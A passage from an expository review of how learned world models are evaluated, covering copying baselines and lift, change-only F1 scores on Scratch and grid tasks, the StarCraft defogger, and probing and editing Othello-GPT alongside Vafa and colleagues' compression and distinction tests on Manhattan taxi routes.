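*Persistence Floors* measures the floor for four released models: DINO-WM, a version of it that Meta trained independently, JEPA-WM and LeWM. The tasks are steering through a maze, getting past a wall and pushing a T-shaped block. These are simulated control environments, not strategy games. They have no opponent and no technology tree, and each prediction covers only five frames. The size of the floors therefore can't be carried over to StarCraft, although the same arithmetic applies there. (The StarCraft II predictor of Zhang, Wang and colleagues does lose to copying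 on enemy positions.)

Copying scored above 0.5 in 28 of the 38 combinations of model, task and way of scoring. With DINO-WM and the most generous way of scoring, it scored between 0.946 and 0.984, so a score of 0.95 would have been poor evidence that the trained models had learned. But the study doesn't show that they failed to learn, because all of them beat copying on every measure of the visual predictions, and DINO-WM's lift ranged from 0.74 to 1.00.

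Untrained predictors with DINO-WM's architecture and random weights scored between 0.53 and 0.55 on all three tasks under the most generous scoring, though their squared error was 8.5 to 32.4 times that of copying. That scoring rewards any output that preserves the constant differences between the numbers describing a patch. A fixed prediction containing only those differences would have scored 0.60 to 0.71.

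One trained model also scored very well but still did worse than copying. In the wall task, JEPA-WM predicted a summary of the agent's own physical state with an R² of 0.956, but copying scored 0.979, which makes the lift −1.12. The agent moves so little in five frames that almost any error is worse than assuming it stands still. The cause of the failure is unknown, and the test set-up may be at fault, since Meta's other model also fell below copying on this measure. The result is therefore stronger evidence that high raw scores can mislead than that JEPA-WM predicts poorly.

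Raw scores can also put models in the wrong order. The researchers trained two versions of their own navigation model that differed only in how many pieces the encoder split the observation into:

| Version | R² | Floor | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| One piece | 0.869 | 0.279 | 0.82 |
| Four pieces | 0.938 | 0.989 | −4.45 |

The version with the higher R² was far worse than copying. Its encoder had produced a list of numbers that barely changed between steps, so a high score was easy to get. (The code for this model is unreleased, so others can't check these figures.)

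Training doesn't necessarily prevent a predictor from copying its input. When copying already gives a small error, learning the rest reduces that error only slightly, so the network may end up repeating its input. The usual safeguards against degenerate solutions stop the encoder from giving every image the same description, but the predictor can still copy a good description unchanged.

Adding copying to a published comparison can change how its results should be interpreted. DINO-WM's original paper ranks five methods by how closely their predicted images resemble the real next frame, on a scale where lower is better. In the block-pushing task, DINO-WM scored 0.007 and the other four scored between 0.039 and 0.063. Copying the previous frame scores 0.035, so DINO-WM did better than copying and the other four did worse. Some of their deficit may come from blur, because their predictions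 pass through an image decoder and the copied frame does not.

*Prediction or Persistence?* (Maheshwari, 2026) independently supports this view with tests on household video. Each model was shown a clip and had to pick its true continuation from eleven clips of the same video, so guessing would succeed 9% of the time. The control was the same model with its predictor switched off, which picks the clip that looks most like the one just shown. V-JEPA 2.1 was right 73.6% of the time and its control 44.4%. The larger of two V-JEPA 2 models reached 43.7%, nearly five times the rate of guessing, but its control reached 39.6%. On one-second clips, the smaller V-JEPA 2 model was right less often than its control (45.2% against 50.0%).

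Few researchers report this comparison. *Persistence Floors* surveys 20 recent papers on world models. Six report only success at a task, not prediction quality. Of the other 14 papers, 11 give no trivial baseline, two acknowledge that their numbers are hard to interpret, and one reports the score that copying earns. The survey covers only what the papers report, so it doesn't show that any of their conclusions are wrong.

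### Scoring only the changes

Researchers can choose a score on which copying gets zero, so they don't have to subtract copying's score afterwards. Lin and Zhang did this with their Scratch programs. They gave a model the current state and an action, and asked it to list the fields that would change and their new values. They got the right answer by running the program in Scratch's own interpreter.

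Suppose an action moves a character from x = 10 to x = 0. Copying the previous state predicts x = 10. A model that predicts x = 5 is right that x changes but wrong about its new value. It may have learned that the action moves the character without learning the rule for how far. Lin and Zhang's main score, value-aware changed-field F1, gives credit only for x = 0. A second score, presence-only F1, also gives credit for x = 5.

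If a step changes four fields, and a model lists five, of which three are the right fields and two also have the right values, then

presence-only F1 = 2 × 3 / (5 + 4) = 0.67

value-aware F1 = 2 × 2 / (5 + 4) = 0.44

The fields that stay the same don't enter into either number, however many there are.

Lin and Zhang tested seven language models on programs built around known mechanisms, first with the program hidden. They scored steps that changed something separately from steps that changed nothing. All figures are percentages.

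| Predictor | Right field and value (F1) | Right field (F1) | Correct when nothing changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.0 | 40.0 | 94 |
| Kimi K3 | 27.3 | 27.3 | 46 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 14.0 | 14.0 | 80 |
| Four other models | 0.0 to 5.0 | 0.0 to 5.0 | 60 to 100 |
| Copying | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100 |
| Fixed heuristic based on the action | 10.3 | not reported | not reported |
| Running the program | 100 | 100 | 100 |

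The other four models, DeepSeek V4 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro, MiMo V2.5 Pro and Qwen3.7 Plus, all scored below the fixed heuristic. One got 0.0 on changes and 100 on the steps without changes, exactly as copying would. GPT-5.6 Sol did the same when Lin and Zhang turned its reasoning off.

On ordinary Scratch projects, rather than programs built for the test, no model predicted any changed value correctly, and the fixed heuristic also scored zero. Claude Opus 5 occasionally named a field that changed, which gave it a presence-only F1 of 4.4%.

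A low score with the program hidden is weak evidence about a model's ability, because the current state and the action may not reveal the rule. So Lin and Zhang repeated the constructed tasks with the program in the prompt. Every model improved by between 22 and 52 points, to scores between 41.9% and 55.4%, and GPT-5.6 Sol rose from third place to first. Missing information therefore explains much of the original failure, but not all of it, since following the program exactly would score 100%.

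Only 17 of the constructed tasks involved a change, so the gap between 30.0% and 27.3% is weak evidence of a real difference. The effect of showing the program is much better supported, because all seven models improved by a wide margin on the same 17 tasks.

In this version of the test, copying's high overlap and its score of zero come from different tasks, as Lin and Zhang acknowledge. Repeating the initial state matched 91.4% of the fields at the end of longer action sequences, while the score of zero comes from single steps. In the other version, the 98.0% and 0.0% describe the same predictions, and they show the same contrast. On another set of long sequences, the models had 88.3% to 94.5% of fields right after 20 steps, which, judging by the 91.4%, is about what copying might achieve.

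Scoring only the changes rewards a model for predicting change everywhere. Kimi K3 came second on the changes but was wrong on more than half of the steps where nothing changed. The same trade-off appeared when Lin and Zhang altered something in a program's run and asked for the new outcome. Kimi K3 scored 40.4% when the alteration changed the outcome and 37.0% when it didn't, while DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 19.7% and 100%. Both scores are needed, because copying the old outcome is always right when the alteration has no effect on it and always wrong otherwise.

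### Results from autumn 2026

Two tests from the autumn of 2026 also account for copying. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote six simulated scenarios for *World Agent*, including a town on the eve of an outbreak and a leaking space station. Eight models predicted how each scenario would develop. The score was again an F1 over changed fields and their new values, so predicting no change scored zero.

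With detailed rules in the prompt, the models scored between 0.24 and 0.72. With only a general description of each process, they scored between 0.03 and 0.15. They were much better at predicting which rules would take effect, scoring between 0.28 and 0.50. This is the x = 5 mistake on a larger scale, but the comparison is somewhat unfair because the general descriptions left out some of the numbers needed to calculate the values, and the models got no feedback from which to infer them. Chen and colleagues note that the low scores partly reflect prior knowledge and guessing.

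In *Grid-Bench*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2026) gave models a grid of about 250 cells, the exact rules and a list of events, such as reflecting a region or sliding objects until they hit an obstacle. The models had to write out the final grid. After 64 events, about half the cells matched their original values, so copying the first grid scored about 50%. The lifts below follow from the published accuracies.

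| Model | Cells right (%) | Copying (%) | Lift | Usable answers out of 192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 5 Sonnet | 90.5 | 49.5 | 0.81 | 58 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 81.6 | 51.0 | 0.62 | 191 |
| GLM-5 | 62.4 | 52.5 | 0.21 | 148 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 56.1 | 50.6 | 0.11 | 151 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 55.6 | 51.1 | 0.09 | 138 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 52.4 | 50.9 | 0.03 | 137 |

MiniMax M2.5 got more than half the grid right but scored almost no better than copying would have. GPT-5.6 Sol clearly applied the rules, but its errors accumulated. Its grid was completely correct 95% of the time after one event and 13% after 64. Claude 5 Sonnet had the highest lift, but it returned a usable grid in fewer than a third of the tasks, and those may have been the easier ones.

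The models in these tests date from September 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. Unlike the defogger, the tested models are all general language models working from a prompt. Lin and Zhang leave open whether a model trained on a program's behavior would do better than the ones they prompted.

### The defogger's gains above a floor

The same arithmetic changes how the defogger's results compare with one another. Plain copying is too easy a reference here. It never predicts a hidden unit, so its F1 on that task is zero and the lift would simply equal the model's score. The best handwritten baseline for each task makes a stricter floor:

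normalised gain = (model − best baseline) / (1 − best baseline)

For the recurrent model on the fine grid, 15 seconds ahead, the F1 scores that Synnaeve and colleagues published give:

| Task | Best baseline | Model | Raw gain | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden units | 0.26 | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| All opponent units | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| Buildings | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.50 |

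Synnaeve and colleagues wrote that their models gained most on predicting units, and the raw gains agree. By normalised gain, buildings come out on top, because the model covers half of the small distance that the baseline left. This would help the case that the defogger learned something like the technology tree. But the figure for buildings is fragile, as the other horizons show:

| Seconds ahead | Hidden units | All opponent units | Buildings |
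|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.55 |
| 15 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.50 |
| 30 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.17 |

With a floor of 0.88, a change of 0.01 in the model's F1 moves the normalised gain by 0.08, compared with little more than 0.01 for hidden units. Chance differences between training runs can therefore produce most of the variation in the last column. Lift has the same weakness, since a tiny B makes A/B very sensitive to small errors, and *Persistence Floors* recommends publishing lift with a margin of error. Synnaeve and colleagues give no margin of error for the defogger. The normalised gain for hidden units is smaller than the gain for buildings at 5 and 15 seconds, but more dependable.

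The calculation also assumes that a perfect score is possible. Nobody could predict where every hidden unit will be in 15 seconds, because the opponent has not yet decided where to send some of them. If the best achievable F1 for hidden units were 0.70 instead of 1, the model's normalised gain would be 0.22 / 0.44 = 0.50, the same as for buildings. The true limit is unknown for both tasks.

F1 creates a further difficulty. If TP is the number of correct predictions, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of misses, then

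1 − F1 = (FP + FN) / (2TP + FP + FN)

The denominator depends on the predictor's own predictions, so it differs between the model and the baseline and doesn't cancel as S does. A normalised gain of 0.30 therefore doesn't mean that the model removed 30% of the baseline's mistakes.

Counting mistakes directly can even reverse the result. For every 100 hidden units, the recurrent model finds 49 and misses 51. Its precision of 0.47 implies about 55 false alarms, for a total of about 106 mistakes if the published averages are treated as simple counts. Copying predicts no hidden units, so it makes only 100 mistakes, even though its F1 is 0.00 and the model's is 0.48. Copying makes fewer mistakes whenever fewer than half of a model's predictions are right, because each correct prediction removes one mistake and each false alarm adds one.

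The defogger may still be useful. A stricter threshold than the one that maximised F1 would have produced fewer false alarms, and a player may prefer two warnings, one of them false, to no warning at all. Whether the defogger is better than copying depends on how harmful a false alarm is compared with a missed unit, and using F1 implicitly fixes that weighting.

The Huber loss on unit counts suits the method better. A perfect prediction has a loss of zero, so the lift over copying is one minus the ratio of the network's loss to copying's loss. This gives 1 − 0.430/1.134 = 0.62 on the fine grid and 1 − 10.40/32.05 = 0.68 on the coarse one. The raw losses on the two grids are not comparable, but the lifts are at least on the same scale. Part of the lift comes from the fact that the network can predict fractions of a unit, which copying cannot do.

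### Easy changes and stricter references

Lift gives a model no credit for predicting things that never change. If researchers add a thousand motionless rocks to the game state, both copying and any sensible model predict them correctly, so A and B stay the same. But a model can still raise its lift by predicting things that change quickly and predictably. Suppose a model is as good as copying, with A = B = 4, and the researchers add the game clock to the state. Copying is now wrong about the time at every step, which might add 16 to B, while A stays at 4 once the model learns to count. Its lift rises from 0 to 1 − 4/20 = 0.8, although it has learned nothing new about the game.

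*Persistence Floors* acknowledges this problem and gives a step counter and a copy of the player's action as examples. The risk is greater when the encoder is a trained network, because it may include such a signal without anyone intending it. Scores based on changed fields have the same weakness, since a timer changes at every step. Researchers can guard against it by reporting lift separately for different parts of the game state, which is easier when those parts are named quantities, such as unit counts, than numbers inside an encoder.

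A more basic objection is that copying is a weak opponent. When values drift back towards their average, a better simple forecast moves the last value part of the way there:

forecast = z̄ + ρ(z_{t−1} − z̄)

This is a first-order autoregressive forecast. Under the same assumptions as before, its R² is ρ², which exceeds copying's 2ρ − 1 by (1 − ρ)². At a correlation of 0.98 the difference is 0.0004, so either forecast works as a reference. At 0.6 the autoregressive forecast scores 0.36 and copying scores 0.20. Below 0.5, copying is worse than always predicting the average.

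The difference matters for the one surveyed paper that reported copying's score. Its model predicted the forces on a robot 0.4 seconds ahead, with an R² of 0.43 on familiar tasks and 0.47 on new ones. Copying scored 0.23 and 0.31, so the model's lifts were 0.26 and 0.23. If the forces meet the assumptions above, the autoregressive forecast would score about 0.38 and 0.43, and the model's lifts over it would be only 0.08 and 0.07. A formula with one fitted number besides the average could then produce most of what looked like learned dynamics.

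In Grid-Bench, an empty grid is sometimes a stricter reference than a copied one. On the tasks where Claude 5 Sonnet gave a usable answer, predicting that every cell was empty scored 56.5%, against 49.5% for copying. Measured against the empty grid, the model's lift falls only slightly, from 0.81 to 0.78.

In a strategy game, the choice of reference matters more as the horizon grows. Copying is very hard to beat over a fraction of a second. But over 30 seconds, both players build more workers and soldiers, so anyone familiar with the game could improve on copying the last observation. A predictor that had learned only the average number of Probes at each minute could therefore have a positive lift.

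## The view that the rules must be tested directly

A predictor can beat copying, and stricter references too, without having learned any rules. Board games allow a more direct test, in which researchers train a network only on lists of moves and then check whether the moves it chooses are legal. They can also search the network's activations for representations of the board or the rules. Researchers who take this approach disagree about how demanding the test should be, and some consider the usual legality tests far too easy.

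### Legal moves from move lists alone

Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021), in *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, trained a small language model from scratch on 200,000 chess games. They wrote each move as a starting square and an ending square, so f1b5 takes the piece on f1 to b5. This let them test the model by giving it the game so far and only the starting square of the next move. Suppose the prompt ends in f1, where a bishop stands. If the model continues with g1, it has probably got the type of piece wrong, because bishops don't move sideways. If it continues with g2, where a pawn of the same colour stands, it has probably failed to track the pawn.

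The test used 1,000 positions, each 51 to 100 moves into a game. The network's first choice was legal 97.7% of the time when the prompt named the piece that the player moved next, and 91.9% of the time when it named another piece that could move. The lower figure is better evidence of whether the network learned the rules, because the players had chosen not to move those other pieces and the network could rely less on what people usually do.

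A harder version of the test covers all of a piece's legal destinations. If there are five, the researchers count how many of the network's top five answers are legal. On average, 85.6% were legal for the piece actually moved in the game and 83.8% for other pieces. Toshniwal and colleagues expected this shortfall because the training games contain only moves that a player thought worth playing.

They also trained a version on games that sometimes included a letter for the type of piece, so that they could prompt it for the location of, for instance, a knight. When prompted with a type of piece other than the one moved next, this version named a correct square 99.6% of the time but a legal destination only 93.1% of the time. It seems to locate pieces more reliably than it applies the rules for moving them.

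Othello-GPT does better still, with an illegal first choice in only 0.01% of positions. To check whether it had simply memorised games, Li and colleagues trained a new network on games that never began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate was still only 0.02% on games it could not have memorised. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) concludes from this that the network must have internalised some regularities in the rules.

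It is harder to say how many regularities a network has learned, because testing only its first choices misses the small probability it gives to illegal moves. Cao and colleagues had Othello-GPT generate 1,000 whole games by sampling moves in proportion to the probabilities it assigned, and 11.5% of the games contained an illegal move. With 58 sampled moves per game, that is an error rate of about 0.2% per move, some twenty times the rate for its first choices.

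### Is the board in the network or in the probe?

The worry that a probe may compute the board itself is older than Othello-GPT. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), Hewitt and Liang compared probes to craftspeople, whose results depend on their own skill as well as their material. They proposed training the same probe on a control task with random labels, which only the probe itself can learn. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of networks, gives their measure as

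selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

If selectivity is low, the probe's success is weak evidence about the network. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes for labelling parts of speech were more selective than nonlinear ones of similar accuracy.

The untrained network that Li and colleagues probed is a different control for the same problem. Its activations also carry information about the moves, so a probe that worked out the game state from the moves by itself should have succeeded there too, but it did far worse.

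Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, offers a way to put such comparisons on one scale. It has the same form as lift, except that the ceiling can be lower than a perfect score:

share of headroom = (probe's score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the accuracy achievable from simple inputs, and the ceiling is the accuracy achievable from the full input. In Othello the ceiling is 100%, because the moves determine the board. With the untrained network as the floor, the best nonlinear probe recovers (98.3 − 74.6) / (100 − 74.6) = 0.93 of the gap between floor and ceiling. The best linear probe for black and white recovers only 0.24, despite its raw accuracy of 79.6%.

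The ceiling matters more in a game with fog, where even a perfect player can't infer everything. In Garg's example from a statistical task, a probe's score fell from 0.64 to 0.40 when the data changed, but the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, and the network recovered about the same share of the headroom as before. A probe for hidden StarCraft units could likewise score worse on new maps only because those maps reveal less about the units.

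An untrained network is still an imperfect control, because training might arrange the moves in a form that makes the board easy to compute and leave the last steps to the probe. A simpler probe can do less of that computation. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) used linear probes, which only compute weighted sums of activations, and introduced the coding of squares as "mine" and "yours".

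| What predicts the contents of each square | Best accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| The most common contents at that point in past games | 61.8 |
| Linear probe for black, white or empty | 75.0 |
| Nonlinear probe for black, white or empty | 98.7 |
| Linear probe for mine, yours or empty | 99.6 |

The two codings contain the same information, but "mine" means black on one turn and white on the next. To convert one to the other, a probe has to combine the disc's owner with whose turn it is, which a weighted sum can't do. So the nonlinear probe in the original experiment did compute something itself, but only this last conversion. Nanda and colleagues also probed an untrained network and got at most 37% accuracy. That control is too weak, since always answering "empty" would be right about 53% of the time. The averages from past games are a better baseline, and the linear probe closes 99% of the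 gap between them and perfect accuracy.

### Editing the board

Even a perfect probe shows only that the activations correlate with the board. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, explain that many philosophers require more than correlation, because any model that compresses its data well will contain variables that correlate with whatever produced the data. For these philosophers, a feature represents something only if it also plays a causal role in the model's behavior and that role explains why the model succeeds.

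Researchers can edit a network's internal board to test whether the network uses it to choose moves. Li and colleagues edited Othello-GPT's internal board one square at a time and compared the network's top N moves with the N moves that would be legal on the edited board. They counted both wrong moves and missing ones, so each wrong choice added two errors. On 1,000 edited boards, the network averaged 0.12 errors, against 2.68 when they left its activations unchanged.

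They repeated this on 1,000 boards that no legal sequence of moves can produce, and the average was even lower, at 0.06. This is the strongest evidence for the internal board, because the network can't have learned statistics about which moves follow a board that never occurs in a game. It must be applying something more general to the parts of the board.

Nanda and colleagues got the same effect with a much simpler edit. If x is a layer's activations, p is the direction that the probe associates with "mine" on some square, and α is a chosen strength, they replaced x with

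x′ = x + αp

Changing a disc's owner in this way left 0.10 errors on average, and erasing a disc left 0.02, against about 2.7 without the edit.

But the network doesn't always work out the whole board before it finds the legal moves. Nanda and colleagues compared the layer at which all 64 squares first become readable with the layer at which the right legal moves first appear. From about move 30 on, the moves often appear first, and increasingly so towards the end of the game. They suggest that the network has a shortcut for late positions, when most empty squares are legal. Editing the board still works in these positions, with 0.11 errors, so the network seems to use the shortcut alongside the board rather than instead of it.

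### From the board to the rules

*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) describes a world model as a mapping of the world, ideally a homomorphism. This is a mathematical term for a mapping that preserves structure. If f translates a board into activations, U is the game's rule for updating the board b after a move m, and U* is the network's own update, then

f(U(m, b)) = U*(m, f(b))

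Updating the predictor's internal state with a move and then translating that state into a board should give the same result as translating first and then making the move on the board. A board probe tests only the translation, f, one position at a time. The rules are in U, which determines how a move changes the board, and in the further rule that determines which moves are legal.

Nanda and colleagues found that a linear probe could detect which discs the latest move had flipped, with an F1 score of 0.97. When they removed this signal for one flipped disc, the network's predictions mostly changed to fit a board on which that disc had not flipped. Measured against that board, the predictions averaged 0.49 errors, compared with 1.69 without the edit.

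Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, looked for the rules in individual neurons. They tried to predict each neuron's activation with a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board. The questions could cover the contents of every square, the latest move and the discs it flipped, with at most four questions in a row. In layer 5, where earlier work had found that the model detects legal moves, the trees explained more than 70% of the variance for 913 of 2,048 neurons. A typical condition is that one square is empty, the next one along a diagonal holds an opponent's disc and the one after that holds the player's own. A move to the empty square is then legal because it traps the single disc in between.

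To check that the network uses these neurons, Singh and colleagues switched off the ones tied to a particular pattern, such as a diagonal that makes H3 legal. They then compared positions where H3 was legal because of that diagonal with positions where it was legal only through a different line. For the 48 squares outside the central 4 by 4 block, the move's probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of the first kind of position and in 0.8% of the second. The effect was specific, as expected if the neurons detect those patterns. But in most positions the network still gave the move a fair share of its probability, and they conclude that other mechanisms contribute.

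What they found looks less like Othello's one general rule than like a large collection of special cases. A person learns once that a move must trap a row of opposing discs, and applies this to every square and direction. The network has separate neurons for separate squares and lines, and some of them are only approximately right. Singh and colleagues describe one from earlier research that responds when a player has just moved to A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4. It then marks B4, C4 and D4 as belonging to the player who moved. But whether both discs flip depends on who owns the disc on D4, which is not part of the condition. Other neurons presumably correct the mistakes. (The method also favours short conditions. A move that traps three discs involves five squares, more than a tree with four questions can check.)

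### Three ways to break a rule

The most direct test so far is the one that Cao and colleagues published in November 2026. They divided illegal Othello moves into three classes:

- R1: the square already has a disc on it.
- R2: the square is empty, but the move traps no opposing discs.
- R3: the move would be legal if it were the other player's turn.

They took positions from 800 random legal games and replaced the move played with an illegal one from each class. The versions of a game are identical up to that move, so a probe can't succeed by recognising the earlier position. They then trained linear probes on the activations at that move and tested them on held-out games.

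The probe that separated legal from illegal moves was 89% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing. A second probe, which also classified the moves, was 78% accurate, compared with 25% for guessing. It performed worst on class R1, with an F1 of 0.64.

That last result is surprising, because R1 violations are the easiest to detect. The move lists never include the four centre squares, which are full from the start, so every R1 violation repeats a square from earlier in the list. A one-line program checking for repeats would catch all of them. The probe's scores therefore don't rank the rules by difficulty, and a low score doesn't show that the network breaks the rule in its own play. The probe measures how the network reacts to an illegal move it has just received, and its training didn't require any particular reaction.

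Cao and colleagues also built a detector that needs no labelled examples of illegal moves. If z_t is the list of activations at move t, they measure how far the activations travel in one move,

d_t = ‖z_t − z_{t−1}‖

and compare this with the usual distance at that point in legal games. Unusually short steps tend to mark violations. Given one illegal and one legal move at random, the detector ranks the illegal one as more suspicious 68% of the time, where chance would be 50%. For R2 the figure is about 76% and for R1 about 60%. Working from a different encoding of the activations raised the overall figure to 75%. At the threshold that balanced the two kinds of error best, the detector still flagged 37% of the legal moves used for comparison, so it is evidence of a faint trace and not yet a practical tool. The researchers leave causal tests, such as pushing the activations towards a violation,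 to later work.

### A guesser that passes the legality test

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues argue that both legality tests and probes can miss serious failures. They illustrate the problem with a game they call cumulative Connect-4. Two players take turns dropping discs into seven columns that each hold n discs. Lining up four discs doesn't end the game, which continues until every column is full. The only illegal move is to play in a full column.

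Now take a "model" that picks one of the seven columns at random, whatever has happened before. It contains no information about the board, and it can go wrong only when at least one column is full. A column can hold anything from 0 to n discs, which makes n + 1 possibilities, and it has room in n of them. The share of states in which all seven columns have room is therefore

(n / (n + 1))⁷

The guesser is certain to make a legal move in 34% of states in the ordinary game, which has 6 rows, and in 99.3% of states with 1,000 rows. A test of single moves would rank the guesser in the 1,000-row game above the chess network.

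Vafa and colleagues prove that a model has recovered the rules completely if it accepts exactly the legal moves after every possible sequence. But a model that is nearly perfect on single moves can still be far from recovering the rules.

The proposed remedy comes from the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a result about formal languages. For example, two boards might differ only in the first column, which can hold 1,000 discs and contains 998 on one board and 996 on the other. All seven columns have room on both boards, so no single move distinguishes them. But the sequence "column 1, column 1, column 1" does, because the first two discs fill the column on the first board, which makes the third illegal there but legal on the other.

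The theorem guarantees that a distinguishing sequence exists for any two states that differ, but it may be long, and most sequences of the same length may not distinguish the states. For one pair of boards that Vafa and colleagues show, the shortest distinguishing sequence has four moves, while about 8.8 × 10²⁷ sequences of 29 moves don't distinguish the boards. Tests therefore have to cover several moves ahead and include the sequences that distinguish two states.

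### Compression and distinction

Vafa and colleagues turn this idea into two tests, which need only the model's predictions and not its activations.

Sequence compression tests whether a model treats move histories that lead to the same state as equivalent. In Othello, two different orders of moves can produce the same board, and the same continuations are then legal after both. The researchers give a pair of such histories a score of 0 if they find a continuation that the model accepts after one and rejects after the other, and 1 if they find none. Compression precision is the average score over many states.

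Sequence distinction tests whether the model treats different states as different. For two histories that lead to different states, the researchers find the shortest sequences that are legal after the first and illegal after the second. Recall is the share of these that the model also accepts after the first and rejects after the second. Precision is the share of the model's own distinguishing sequences that correctly distinguish the states. If ten sequences separate two boards and the model gets four of them right, recall is 0.4. If the model separates the boards with eight sequences and six of those are correct, precision is 0.75.

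The random guesser shows why both tests are necessary. It accepts the same continuations after every history, so it gets a perfect compression score, but its distinction recall is 0 because it never separates any two boards.

### The street map of Manhattan

The main experiment uses taxi routes, which have the same form as a game. The state is the current intersection and the destination, and a legal move is a turn onto a street that exists. The map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Vafa and colleagues trained networks to predict the next turn on three kinds of route: the shortest path between two points, the shortest path after randomly changing the length of each street to imitate traffic, and random walks. They also trained a linear probe to read the current intersection from the networks' activations.

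| Training routes | Next turn legal | Probe accuracy | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained network) | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest paths with traffic | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| True map | 1.00 | not applicable | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

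All three trained networks passed the usual tests of whether a network has learned the map. Their first choice of turn was almost always legal, the probe found the right intersection at least 91% of the time, and the first network found the true shortest path on 97% of new trips. But for 90% of the states tested, the first network accepted a continuation after one history and rejected it after another that led to the same place.

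A one-step test can miss large failures, as it did for the network trained on random walks. The network distinguished different states almost perfectly, and its compression precision was 1.00 when the researchers compared only single next turns. That precision fell to 0.50 when they compared longer continuations.

Vafa and colleagues tested whether this network had the right map and just made occasional slips in writing down directions. They reconstructed a street map from its routes and, to favour the network, added a false street only when a route could not fit the real ones. The resulting map included streets with physically impossible directions and others that would have to pass above neighbouring streets. They then added random errors to routes from the true map, at the same rate as the network's errors, and reconstructed a map from those. This map was much closer to the real Manhattan,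 which suggests that the network's errors are not just slips.

A network can also pass the tests. Othello-GPT trained on random games scored 0.98 on compression precision, 0.99 on distinction precision and 1.00 on recall. The version trained on championship games did badly, and it broke down when the researchers forced it to take legal detours, as did the taxi networks trained on shortest paths. The new results are therefore consistent with the older evidence about Othello-GPT's internal board.

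General language models did worse on a small logic puzzle about who sits in which of three seats. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle, but its compression precision was 0.21, meaning that it often treated equivalent descriptions of a situation differently. These models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones may well do better.

### How much depends on the threshold

A language model gives every move at least a tiny probability, so Vafa and colleagues had to decide when a model "accepts" one. For the main results, every move in a continuation had to have a probability above 0.01. They also tried other thresholds, in a smaller run that gave slightly different figures for 0.01:

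| Threshold | Random walks: compression | Random walks: recall | Shortest paths: compression | Shortest paths: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| 0.01 | 0.46 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| 0.0001 | 0.79 | 0.97 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| 0.000001 | 0.99 | 0.11 | 0.70 | 0.29 |

With a very low threshold, a model accepts almost everything, so it scores high on compression and low on recall, like the random guesser. No threshold gives either network perfect scores, and Vafa and colleagues conclude that none of the networks recovered the map. That seems right, but it is much less certain how badly the random-walk network failed. At a threshold of 0.0001, it scores 0.79 and 0.97, which looks more like a good map with some faults than an incoherent one.

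The threshold also affects what the Othello result means. About 0.2% of the moves Othello-GPT samples are illegal, and it probably gives many of these a probability below 0.01. The test counts such moves as rejected, so it can give a nearly perfect score to a network that breaks the rules in about one game in nine.

Compression also seems harsh because a pair of histories fails if the model treats just one of 30 sampled continuations differently after one history than after the other. A low score could therefore come from rare slips. The published figures make this unlikely for the network trained on shortest paths, which scored 0.14 with 10 samples and 0.10 with 30. If the failures came from rare, independent slips, tripling the number of samples would have cut the score to about 0.14³, or 0.003. Since the score hardly fell, the model must treat a good share of the continuations differently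 for most failing pairs.

The distinction scores of the two shortest-path networks are harder to interpret. These networks were trained only on efficient routes, so they were unlikely to assign even 1% probability to a legal turn in the wrong direction. The test counts a probability below 1% as rejecting the move, whether the network has not learned that the street exists or has learned only that efficient routes don't take it.

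### Beyond finite automata

Both metrics assume that the true rules form a deterministic finite automaton, a system with a finite number of states in which every action is either illegal or leads to exactly one next state. Othello and chess fit this description. Vafa and colleagues name the assumption as their main limitation. They expect the core ideas to carry over to more complicated worlds, but leave that to future work.

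A compression test would be hard to apply to StarCraft because it needs two different histories that end in the same state, which real matches almost never produce. Even if two players did reach the same state, fog could mean they had scouted different parts of the map, and a good predictor should then make different predictions for them because they have different evidence. The test would have to compare histories that justify the same beliefs about the hidden state, and nobody can check that by running the game program alone. The defogger also predicts unit counts rather than actions, so it never accepts or rejects a move.

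The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* reconciles the Othello and Manhattan results by separating two senses of "world model". A network has a world model in the weak sense if a probe can read the state of the world from its activations. In the strong sense, the model must also be coherent, be used by the network, and support generalisation to new situations. The taxi networks have a world model only in the weak sense, while Othello-GPT comes close to having one in the strong sense. The textbook also describes a 2025 follow-up in which Vafa and others trained models on planetary orbits. These models predicted the orbits accurately, but the force laws implied by their predictions did not carry over to new problems as Newton's do.

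Cao and colleagues take the Manhattan paper's findings as a reason to look in the activations for the rules as well as the board. But they studied only the Othello-GPT trained on random games, which had already passed the compression and distinction tests. Their probes would be more informative on the version trained on championship games, where the probes could show whether the activations separate illegal moves from legal ones that experts would never play.

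## The view that play is the test

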